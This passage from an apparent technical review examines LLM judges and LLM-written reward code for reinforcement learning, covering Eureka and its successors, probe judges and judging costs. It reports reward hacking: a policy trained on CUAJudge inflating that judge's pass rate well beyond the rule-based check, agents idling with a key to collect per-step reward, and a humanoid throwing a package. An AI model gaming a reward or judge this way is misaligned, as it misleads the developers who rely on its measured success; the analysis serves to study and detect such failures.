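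SeekJudge scores the same three searches differently, giving +0.15 to each one that completes a sub-goal and −0.05 to the pointless repeat. Their average is 0.083, compared with 0.15 for an attempt without the repeat. SeekJudge doubles this average and adds it to the score for the whole record, so the wasted search lowers the attempt's total by about 0.13. An attempt with fewer wasted steps scores higher, but every step within an attempt still gets the same advantage.

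The evidence that step scores improve training is mixed. Redistribution raised Qwen3-8B's score on 400 hard questions from 29.9% to 31.4%, a gain small enough to be noise. When Wan and colleagues gave each step its own reward, the change in test success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points across six settings, with no consistent gain. Their step labels may be too unreliable for this. On CUAStepBench, SeekJudge found only 33% of the wrong steps, and fewer than half of the steps it marked as wrong were wrong. Averaging over a record cancels some of these errors, but rewarding each step separately trains the agent on all of them. Fan and colleagues report much larger gains in text-based environments from a decision model that scores every step.

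### Tasks that no program can check

The experiments on computer and phone agents measured success with programmatic checks, but developers most need a judge for tasks that have no such check. A program can check whether an agent changed a setting or saved a file, but not whether it made a presentation more persuasive. A judge that does well on the first kind of task may do badly on the second.

SeekJudge also relied on the check during preparation, because Wan and colleagues fitted the scoring model for their training runs to about 1,000 attempts that OSWorld's rules had labelled. When they used the version fitted to the offline benchmarks instead, the agent succeeded on 36.5% of the slide tasks, compared with 30.4% for the rules and 38.8% for the full system. They tried this with only one agent and one group of tasks. For a task without a check, a developer would have to get such labels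 from people or depend on a scoring model fitted to other tasks.

Using the same check for training and testing also favours agents trained on it, since its mistakes carry over to the test. This makes the phone experiments hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained the same phone agent on easy tasks with four rewards, one of which was the rule-based check they also used to grade it. The best success rate on those tasks was 54.6% with the check as the reward, 45.4% with GPT-5-mini as judge, 42.6% with GPT-5.2 and 39.9% with Qwen. The order was the same on the full suite of 116 tasks. SeekJudge also did worse than the rules on its training tasks and better only on held-out ones, so the two results may not conflict.

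Rule-based checks can also be wrong. Wan and colleagues had a person review 71 records on which the rules and a Codex judge disagreed, without revealing which verdict came from the judge. The person agreed with the judge on 48 of them. When a judge passes more attempts than the rules do, some of the extra passes may be real successes that the rules missed.

Yet the rule-based check also exposed the worst case of apparent reward hacking in these runs. While Qwen3-VL-8B trained on CUAJudge's verdicts, the share of attempts that CUAJudge passed rose by 30.1 percentage points, but the share that the rules passed rose by only 5.1. With SeekJudge, these shares rose by 13.7 and 9.5 points. On a task without such a check, a developer would have seen only the judges' figures, and CUAJudge would have looked like the better reward.

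## Experiments with reward functions written as code

People wrote the programmatic checks that graded agents on desktops and phones. For robots and games, a language model can write such a program. Unlike the small network that scored messages in Motif, the program is usually a few dozen lines that a person can read. Researchers test the code by training a policy on it and measuring how often the policy succeeds.

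### Paying an agent to hold a key

An agent in a small grid world with two rooms might have to pick up a key, unlock the door between the rooms and walk to a goal square. It receives a reward of 1 only at the goal. An untrained agent almost never completes all three steps by chance, so a designer might shape the reward by adding 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door.

It is easy to pay for a condition when the designer meant to pay for an event:

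```python
reward = 0.0
if at_goal:
    reward += 1.0     # this also ends the episode
if carrying_key and not door_open:
    reward += 0.02    # paid again at every step
```

Suppose an episode lasts at most 500 steps and the agent picks up the key at step 20. If it opens the door ten steps later and reaches the goal ten steps after that, it collects 10 × 0.02 + 1 = 1.2. If it stands still with the key until time runs out, it collects 480 × 0.02 = 9.6. Opening the door ends the reward of 0.02 per step, so the agent collects more by standing still than by going straight to the goal.

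Training algorithms usually discount later rewards, which reduces the gap but does not close it. With a discount of 1% per step, the two behaviours are worth about 1.01 and 1.98 when the agent picks up the key. Standing still remains the better choice for any reward above roughly 0.009 per step.

Language models do write such code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes a program by Claude Haiku 4.5 that gave a reward of 0.01 for each step the agent held the key. It also gave 0.25 once for opening the door, which would be enough to make opening it worthwhile in the example above. The agent succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. Another program gave 0.02 for every step forward, and its agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

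In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that cannot change which policy is best. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is

F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in the example. Let the potential be 0 without the key and 0.5 with it. Picking up the key then pays 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, but each further step of holding it costs 0.005, and dropping it costs 0.5. An agent that picks up the key and drops it at the next step gains 0.495 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.

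The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. When the discounted shaping rewards are added up, the γΦ(*s′*) from each step cancels the −Φ(*s*) from the next. If the potential is zero once the episode ends, the only term left is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does.

Generated code rarely has this form. Typical programs add up bonuses and penalties for distance, speed and milestones, and neither Wang and colleagues' system nor Eureka requires anything stricter. Giving each bonus only once prevents the key-holding problem, but it can still give a worse route a higher total reward than a better one.

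### How Eureka searches for a reward

Eureka (2023) turned writing reward code into an automatic search. It needs a simulator, a short task description and a success measure already written as code.

1. A script extracts the parts of the simulator's source code that define what a reward program can read, such as the positions of a robot hand's fingertips. It leaves out any existing reward.
2. GPT-4 reads this code and the task description, then writes 16 reward programs. Each program reports its components separately as well as their total.
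3. The simulator trains a policy on each program that runs without errors.
4. The success measure scores the policies, and Eureka keeps the program behind the best one.
5. The next prompt contains that program and a summary of how each component and the success measure changed during training. GPT-4 writes 16 variations, and the cycle repeats.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, which took up to 400 training runs. They then trained five new policies on each final reward and averaged the results.

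The summary in the last step helps because a single success score does not show why a reward failed. For example, if one component stays flat throughout training, the policy may not be responding to it. When Ma and colleagues removed the component statistics, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. Feedback also helped more than extra attempts, since two rounds of 16 programs gave better results than 32 programs written at once.

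The search scores a program only by the policy it produces, so a faulty component can survive. Ma and colleagues' printed example, a reward for turning an object in a robot hand, includes an "angular velocity penalty" that seems to work backwards. The penalty applies when the object spins faster than 0.5, but it shrinks as the speed rises, from almost 0.2 just above that threshold to about 0.001 at 1.5. Someone who checked the program by reading its variable names would misunderstand what it rewards.

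### Eureka against expert-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, from a four-legged walker to a pair of dexterous hands. They report that its rewards outperformed the experts' on 83% of tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. Eureka also produced the first policy that could spin a pen rapidly in a simulated five-fingered hand, although this required training in stages, and a policy trained from scratch could not complete one turn.

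The researchers who built the benchmarks wrote the expert rewards and tuned the training settings to make them work, which gave those rewards an advantage. But a benchmark designer may stop once a reward works reasonably well, while Eureka tried hundreds of programs. A fairer test would give an expert the same 400 training runs.

In another experiment, Eureka started from a human-written reward and did better than either that reward or Eureka alone on every task tried, even where the human reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suspect that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

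Two related systems, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards, appeared in the same year. Text2Reward can revise its reward code in response to comments from people. Language to Rewards is more restricted. One prompt turns the request into a structured description of the motion, and a second turns that description into calls to reward functions that people wrote beforehand. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Language to Rewards performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but much worse on dexterous ones, even though the researchers had built its functions from parts of the expert rewards. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later found Text2Reward roughly level with Eureka on two benchmarks and ahead on a third.

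Eureka depends on simulation, which limits where people can use it. Ma and colleagues used a simulator that trains policies up to a thousand times faster than usual, and no laboratory could carry out 400 training runs on a physical robot. Every result in the rest of this section also comes from simulation.

The success measure is a second limit, because Eureka uses the same measure to choose programs and to report results. Scores are noisy, so choosing the highest of many favours programs that scored well by luck. The five fresh training runs remove most of that luck, but they do not correct faults in the measure. If the measure counts a package as delivered when the robot throws it at the target, Eureka can select a reward program that encourages throwing and report a success.

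### When one program succeeds and the next fails

Wang and colleagues studied the failures more closely, mainly in small grid worlds. They ran each task ten times. In each run, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward program, and they trained a policy on it for 3,000 episodes. In a second condition, the program went through up to three rounds of refinement before this training. In each round, they trained a policy for 500 episodes, used simple rules to check for signs of trouble, and had Haiku revise the code. One rule flagged programs whose policies earned a high shaped reward but succeeded less than 20% of the time, which is the pattern that key-holding produces. The table shows success rates at the end of training.

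| Task | No shaping | One program | Refined program | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, small grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, large grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

DoorKey is the task with the key, door and goal. An agent almost never succeeds by chance on the large grid, so the results there show what shaping can do in that situation. On LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, it often succeeded without shaping, and a single generated program lowered its success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%. Refinement recovered some of the loss, but the result was not clearly better or worse than no shaping. On two harder tasks not shown here, every method had a success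 rate of 1% or less.

Wang and colleagues mostly found two kinds of mistake. Some programs gave small rewards at every step that outweighed the reward for finishing. Others contained errors about how the simulator worked, such as treating the action number for "turn left" as a direction of travel. The second kind disappeared from the accepted programs when the prompt fully described the simulator.

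The average on the large DoorKey grid was 58.3%, but the standard deviation across runs was 47 points, close to the largest possible, so most programs must have either nearly solved the task or failed at it. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained policies on every combination of five programs and five random seeds. Differences between the programs Haiku wrote accounted for 96% of the variance (interval 66% to 100%). The share was about 50% on KeyCorridor (interval 0% to 90%), and 19% and 7% on two continuous-control tasks, also with wide intervals.

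When the program matters this much, trying another one makes more sense than training again on a bad one. If each program either works or fails, and 58.3% work, then at least one of three will work 1 − 0.417³ = 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues wrote three programs, trained briefly on each and kept the best, and the final policies succeeded 92.3% of the time. Most of the gain from refinement on this task was therefore available without any diagnosis.

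### How much does refinement add?

The refined programs had an advantage besides the feedback. Their prompts included a list of common mistakes that the single-program prompt lacked. Wang and colleagues separated the two by removing parts of the revision prompt:

| Information given for the revision | DoorKey, large grid | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Training results, list of common mistakes and diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
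| Training results and list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Training results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

The list of mistakes accounted for most of the difference on KeyCorridor. The diagnosis may also have contributed, but neither gap between the first two rows is statistically clear.

The 86.7% on KeyCorridor also looks too high. Five smaller reruns with the same settings, used as baselines for other experiments in the paper, gave between 35% and 71%, averaging about 50%. The same reruns on DoorKey gave 93% to 100%, so that result is much more reliable.

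A stricter test gave both conditions the same complete description of the simulator and the same design advice. Each refined run also started from the same program and random seed as the unrefined run it was compared with. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with three models, using ten pairs of runs for each row:

| Model and task | One program | Refined | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
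| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5, DoorKey | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

No effect remained significant after correction for six comparisons, but for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor the test had almost no chance of finding one. Only four of the ten pairs differed, and all four improved. The p-value is the share of the 16 possible ways to assign signs to those four differences that give a result at least this extreme. Two do, so the p-value is 2/16 = 0.125, the smallest possible with four differences, or 0.75 after correction. The experiment therefore leaves it uncertain how much refinement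 helps, if at all.

The fuller prompt may have mattered as much as the feedback. Haiku's single programs scored about 21 points higher on both tasks than in the first experiment, although both estimates are noisy. Wang and colleagues also compared refinement with a small Eureka-style search that used the same number of model calls and training episodes. The search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement, but neither difference is statistically clear.

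Automatic diagnosis can also do harm. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has no yes-or-no measure of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero for every policy. This triggered the rule for detecting high reward with low success every time, and Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward. The resulting policies scored 525, against 882 for policies trained on the simulator's default reward with the same total number of episodes. Wang and colleagues replaced the faulty rule with one that followed the trend in the score, which ended the false alarms but did not improve the result.

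### Searching more widely than Eureka

Eureka builds each round on the single best program so far, so it can spend all five rounds improving a mediocre idea. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange the programs in a tree instead. Each branch starts from a program and leads to its revisions. To decide where to continue, the system calculates

branch score = best results so far + λ × (√(2 ln(*N* + 1)/*n*) + the model's own estimate of the program's promise),

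where *N* counts the visits to the parent and *n* the visits to the branch itself. The square root is large for neglected branches, and λ shrinks as the search goes on, so the system explores first and concentrates on good programs later. The language model revises a program in one of five ways: changing its structure, changing its weights, borrowing parts from other successful programs, reviewing the branch's history, or writing something deliberately different.

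*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves good reward components in a pool, rather than saving whole programs, and builds each program as a weighted sum of them. The weights combine the language model's assessment with how closely each component tracked the success measure during training. If a round makes results worse, the system returns to the previous pool.

Both papers report large gains on seven tasks from one of Eureka's benchmarks. They use a normalized score that is 0 for a policy trained directly on the success measure and 1 for one trained on the expert's reward:

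normalized score = (system's result − success-measure result) / |expert's result − success-measure result|.

This formula can let one task dominate the average. On the cabinet task, in which a robot arm opens a drawer, the expert's reward scored 0.11 and the success measure alone scored 0.04, a gap of only 0.07. RF-Agent scored 0.79 with GPT-4o, which gives a normalized score of about 10.7, while its other six normalized scores are between 1.0 and 2.1. The last column below shows the averages without the cabinet task.

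| Paper and model | System | Average, seven tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| | RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

When the cabinet task, which involves opening a drawer, is excluded, tree search still helps GPT-4o-mini considerably but helps GPT-4o much less. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest of the three models, Eureka then ranks first, so its successors' advantage in that experiment comes entirely from the cabinet task. On that task, the expert's reward was barely better than no reward.

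Results on the two-handed manipulation tasks follow the same pattern. Gao and colleagues found a clear lead for RF-Agent on ten of these tasks with GPT-4o-mini. When Liu and colleagues reran the comparison with the newer model, RF-Agent averaged 0.651, Eureka 0.664 and MLREF 0.708. Of their 17 tasks overall, Eureka had the best average on eight, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three. Results on several tasks varied so much between training runs that the order could easily change. Still, a better model seems to remove much of the need for a more sophisticated search method.

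Yang and colleagues reduce the amount of training instead. In a batch of programs, many contain the same components with different weights, and Eureka trains a policy on every one. Their system measures how unusual a component is as

uncertainty = 1 − share of the programs that contain a nearly identical component.

If 12 of 16 programs reward closeness to the target in the same way, that component's uncertainty is 0.25. Before training starts, the system drops programs whose components duplicate those of another program. A standard numerical optimizer then tunes the weights of the remaining programs, running more trials for the unusual ones. Dropping the duplicates loses little because the optimizer would have adjusted their weights anyway.

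Across three benchmarks, this approach needed about half as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best reward. With equal numbers of runs, it raised success from 47% to 68% on two-handed manipulation and from 45% to 79% on another set of manipulation tasks. On the benchmark that includes the cabinet, the normalized score rose from 1.61 to 3.42. The paper's text reports this as a 132% gain, but its figures give 113%. The average may depend heavily on the cabinet here too.

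### Following the instruction as well as reaching the goal

A success measure often checks only the final state. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package instead. Because the package reached the target, neither the success measure nor Eureka's training statistics showed a problem.

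Their system adds feedback from video. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks, writes reward programs and evaluates recordings of the trained policies, scoring each subtask from 0 to 1 and explaining what went wrong. The system then revises the program with the highest average score. In one round, the robot pushed the package with its chest. GPT-5 changed the program to multiply the reward for forward motion by the contact of whichever hand was touching the package less, so pushing it forward earned nothing unless both hands were on it.

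On four humanoid tasks, this raised the instruction-following score from 0.47 with Eureka to 0.70, but the success rate was slightly lower, at 0.42. On twelve simpler tabletop tasks, the two systems scored similarly on both measures. In a separate test on two tasks, most of the improvement came from adding video analysis to Eureka.

GPT-4.1 assigned the final scores for following the instruction, and no people checked them. The new system had chosen its programs using a similar judgment by GPT-5, whereas Eureka had not, so each system did better on the kind of measure that had guided it. If the two OpenAI models misread videos in the same way, the comparison would not reveal it. Policies trained against judges of text have exploited this kind of shared error. In an earlier experiment by Ma and colleagues, people gave Eureka written comments on how a humanoid ran, and most of 20 volunteers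 preferred the resulting gait to a faster one that Eureka found by itself.

### Doing without a given success measure

Some tasks have no programmed measure of success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that writes its own measure from a plain-language description of the robot and the task. A language model proposes ways to measure success and turns them into three evaluation programs, which vote on the best reward program in each round.

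Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten complete searches per task with GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model. They did the same for Eureka, which they supplied with a success measure. The table shows how policies trained on the final rewards performed with new random seeds.

| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
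| Four-legged "ant", speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.82 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

With both systems, the best of ten searches often beat the simulator's default reward, but the average search did worse than the default on every task, including a pole-balancing task not shown here. A developer who ran either system once with this model would probably have been better off keeping the default.

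The best-of-ten results also depend on the researchers' success measures. LEARN-Opt searched without these measures, but Cardenoso and Caarls used them to identify the best of the ten final rewards. A user without such a measure would have ten candidates and no independent way to choose between them. When the researchers also supplied the measure during the search, the average ant speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01 and the quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The other three tasks improved slightly or not at all.

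Reward code has also spread from robots to language models. *RLAR*, published in March 2026, describes a system that writes reward tools, or selects existing ones, to train a language model. The option to select another kind of tool matters for answers that code cannot check. But the system can select a bad tool, and answers graded with it can then receive the wrong reward. As with LEARN-Opt, someone still needs an independent measure to detect the error.

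### Does a stronger model write better rewards?

In most of these experiments, a stronger language model led to better results. When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, Eureka's results got worse, though they still matched or exceeded the experts' on most tasks in one of the two benchmarks. Moving from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o raised Eureka's normalized average, excluding the cabinet task, from 0.83 to 1.19, and RF-Agent's from 1.25 to 1.34.

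Liu and colleagues found the largest effect when they replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o in their system and tested it on three tasks. Success at twisting off a bottle cap fell from 98.7% to 4.1%, and the average over the three tasks fell to 41% of its original level. Removing any one part of the system reduced performance less. In Wang and colleagues' matched test, refined programs by Opus 5 solved KeyCorridor 99.9% of the time, compared with 46.5% for Haiku 4.5. That gap is too large to be due to chance, even with ten runs each.

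The advantage depends on the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote nearly perfect rewards for DoorKey on its first attempt but reached only 62.7% on KeyCorridor, where Opus 5 reached 84.2%. Cardenoso and Caarls compared several small and medium-sized models and found that the best of ten searches with a cheap model could match the larger ones on most tasks. On the humanoid task, the only combination that beat the default reward used GPT-4.1-nano to write the rewards and the somewhat stronger GPT-4.1-mini to evaluate them.

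Newer models may also have an advantage because their training data included the benchmarks. Ma and colleagues argued that GPT-4's training data probably contained little about their benchmarks, which appeared around or after its cutoff. That argument doesn't hold for later models, because the benchmarks have been public for years and Ma and colleagues promised to publish all of Eureka's generated rewards. A 2026 model that writes a good reward for the same robot hand may be partly reproducing one from its training data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their models were trained on the grid worlds or their code. A new robot with an unfamiliar task would be a better test.

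When a stronger model helps, it is easier to afford for writing reward code than for direct judging, because the number of calls needed to write the code does not grow with the length of training.

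## What judging costs, and whether cheaper judges suffice

A judge inside the training loop has to read every answer the policy generates, so its price matters far more than the price of a model that only writes reward code.

### The bill for one training pass

Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 prompts, samples 8 answers to each and grades every answer on 10 criteria. One pass over the prompts needs 10,000 × 8 × 10 = 800,000 verdicts. If each verdict takes its own request, and each request uses 2,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) for the instructions, the question, the answer and one criterion, the judge reads 1.6 billion tokens. These sizes are illustrative, but the prices below are the list prices that Norman and colleagues recorded for their judges in April 2026.

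| Judge | Released | Price per million input tokens | Bill for the pass | κ, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $240 | 0.325 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | $0.15 | $240 | 0.687 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | $1.00 | $1,600 | 0.653 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | $2.00 | $3,200 | 0.841 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $2.50 | $4,000 | 0.309 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $5.00 | $8,000 | 0.875 |

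The two most accurate judges here are expensive, but among the others, price doesn't reliably indicate quality. GPT-OSS-120B identifies correct answers far better than GPT-4o at about a seventeenth of the price. It also costs the same per input token as GPT-4o-mini. In the medical and science training runs, GPT-OSS-120B was the strong judge and GPT-4o-mini the weak one, so the better reward did not require a higher input price.

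The table excludes the cost of the judge's output. Norman and colleagues ignored this cost because their judges returned short verdicts, but many judges reason before they answer, and providers charge more for output than for input. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Our Own Jev*, recorded $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for a leading model they used as a judge at PayPal. If each verdict in the example came with 300 tokens of reasoning at five times the input price, the bills would rise by 75%, to $420 for the cheapest judges and $14,000 for the most expensive.

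Judging all ten criteria in one request removes most of the input tokens. If each criterion takes 100 of the 2,000 tokens, a request with all ten contains 2,900, and the pass needs 80,000 such requests, or 232 million tokens. The input bill falls by about 85%, to $35 or $1,160. If the judge still reasons about each criterion separately, however, the output stays the same. With 300 tokens of reasoning per criterion, the total bill falls by only 49%, to about $215 or $7,160.

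Measured savings are of that size or smaller. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three judges both ways and found that judging the whole rubric at once cut their costs by 45%, 44% and 18%. The last judge ran through a reseller that charged relatively more for the combined requests. Zhang and colleagues found that combined grading can also make the reward slightly worse.

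Caching avoids that problem, because many providers store text that several requests share and charge less to reuse it. At the rates PayPal paid, storing text cost 25% more than ordinary input, and rereading it cost 90% less. If each prompt ends with the criterion, nine of every ten requests can reuse the 1,900 tokens before it. This cuts the input bill by about 75%, and the judge still considers one criterion at a time.

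### Money, computing time and waiting time

A developer who runs an open judge on their own hardware uses GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they are in use. The training run may also have to wait for the verdicts, whoever owns the hardware. A change that greatly reduces either the GPU-hours or the wait may barely affect the other.

When Wang and colleagues trained their search agents with ordinary GRPO, a run took 8.8 hours on four GPUs. With GPT-OSS-120B judging each search, it took 11.7 hours on five, one of them reserved for the judge. The 33% increase they report is in elapsed time. GPU-hours rose 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5, and accuracy improved by 1.5 points. GPT-OSS-120B also needs unusually little computing power for its size, because it uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token and fits on one GPU.

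The judge can also account for most of the cost of a run. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check a claim against a document by asking and answering questions about it. Qwen3-32B supplied five of the seven rewards, for example by judging whether the document could answer each question. A second run replaced Qwen3-32B with eight classifiers of about 400 million parameters each, one for each kind of judgment.

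| | Qwen3-32B as judge | Small classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 120 hours | 48 hours |
| GPU-hours | 240 | 48 |
| Accuracy, nine familiar benchmarks | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy, CoverBench (new sources) | 62.5% | 61.0% |
| Accuracy, LLM-AggreFact (new sources) | 77.0% | 76.4% |

Training the classifiers took another 24 GPU-hours, so the first run with them took 72 in total and each later one 48. These figures leave out the compute needed to produce the training data, which consisted of Qwen3-32B's verdicts from earlier runs, as many as 250,000 for one classifier. A developer without such a record would have to produce it. The saving is also slightly uncertain, because elsewhere the paper says an ordinary run takes 48 hours on four GPUs. That would be 192 GPU-hours, making the saving 75% instead of 80%.

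The classifiers could be small because they answered the same eight questions about every claim. A rubric judge is given new criteria with each prompt, so it has to interpret the criteria as well as the answer.

For some tasks, a developer can reduce the number of checks instead. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the system finds the most common result among the policy's answers to a mathematics problem and tries to prove only that result in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. If the proof succeeds, every answer with that result receives a reward, so one check serves the whole group. If it fails, the system penalises the most common result and divides small rewards and penalties among the other answers. The trained policies solved about as many problems on the first attempt as policies trained on the known answers. But the method needs problems with a short final answer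 and a formal statement, so it cannot replace a judge of essays or medical advice.

Scheduling can also reduce waiting without reducing the work, as it did for SeekJudge.

### A probe on a small model

A small language model may recognise whether an answer meets a criterion even when it cannot state the verdict reliably. As it reads a prompt, its layers convert the text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which it uses to predict the next word. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers directly. In August 2026, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used one of the simplest kinds:

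probability that the criterion is met = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and the weights w and the constant b are the only numbers that training adjusts. The language model itself does not change.

The researchers fitted the probes to GPT-4o's yes-or-no labels on science rubrics. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote out its verdicts, its agreement with GPT-4o on new answers was only 0.443 (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect). A probe on the same model reached 0.835, and 0.805 with only 100 training questions.

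They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO five times, changing only the judge, and had GPT-4o grade the finished policies. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

| Judge in training | Agreement with GPT-4o | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on 0.6B model | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe on 1.7B model | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe on 4B model | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe on 8B model | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model writing its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

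The probe on the 1.7B model used 2.33 hours of judging time, compared with 24.98 hours for the 8B model that wrote its verdicts. The whole run was only 21% shorter, at 8 hours 52 minutes instead of 11 hours 12 minutes. The reduction was smaller because the system processes many verdicts at once, and training still includes generating the policy's answers and updating its weights.

The larger probes agreed more closely with GPT-4o but produced worse policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that these probes gave more scores close to 0 or 1, which left GRPO with smaller score differences between answers. Other experiments have found the same problem with coarse scores. Variation between training runs could also explain some of the pattern.

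The comparison with the 8B judge favours the probe, because GPT-4o both labelled the probe's training data and graded the policies. The probe had learned GPT-4o's standards, while the 8B judge had only its prompt. In a blind check, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy's answers to the untrained model's on 72 of 100 questions. The policy also improved from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, which has known answers. Both results show that training improved the policy, but neither compares it with the policy trained on the 8B judge, so the evidence for its lead over that policy comes only from grading by models.

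So the method still depends on a stronger model, but for far fewer verdicts. The probe used in training learned from 3,766 labels, which cost about $2.43, and it also learned any mistakes in them. A probe's agreement with GPT-4o fell from 0.835 to 0.741 on answers written by two other models. A policy whose style changes during training may therefore need new labels, though at this price a developer could afford to buy them often.

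At PayPal, Weng and colleagues trained an in-house judge on a leading model's labels to sort about 148,000 records of coding sessions. The judge costs about $0.06 per 1,000 sessions, compared with $6.30 for the leading model, and keeps private code inside the company. It matched the leading model's labels on 83% to 85% of sessions when classifying them as coding work or not, but on only 68% to 70% when choosing among eight subject areas. The company's older stored labels had also gone out of date. Where two fresh judges agreed, their label matched the stored one only 27% of the time. A cheap judge trained on the old labels would have reproduced them, so each major change in the categories requires new labels from a person or a stronger model.

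### Models that only return probabilities

Some companies now sell or release general-purpose models for this kind of work, called decision models. A decision model takes a text, a question and a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. TypeSafe's Jev made the format popular. Perplexity's Decider is an open model of the same kind, built on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters.

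Fan and colleagues used Jev to supply the step rewards in their household and shopping experiments. The calls cost less than $20 per run and took under 2% of the training time. Each run included 19,200 attempts, so judging every step of an attempt cost about a tenth of a cent. Adding these rewards to GRPO raised success from 66% to 90% on household tasks in familiar rooms, and from 59% to 72% on the shopping site. Programs measured success in both environments, so a grader's preferences cannot explain the gains. The household agents also finished sooner, and the whole training run was shorter than one without the judge.

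Rao and Callison-Burch made the broadest comparison between decision models and ordinary judges. They took 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion from seven public benchmarks with human labels, and divided them into nine panels. The three ordinary judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' faster, cheaper ranges. Every judge received the same criteria, without examples. The table shows how often each judge's label exactly matched the human label when the ordinary judges assessed one criterion at a time. "Raters" is how often one human rater matched the average of the others.

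| Panel | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 81.0% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 79.2% | – |
| Health advice | 77.1% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% | – |
| Language learners' essays | 13.4% | 47.1% | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 51.4% |
| Single dialogue turns | 56.2% | 50.1% | 57.7% | 60.6% | 59.5% | 63.8% |
| Whole dialogues | 48.6% | 41.1% | 46.7% | 56.9% | 46.9% | 64.9% |
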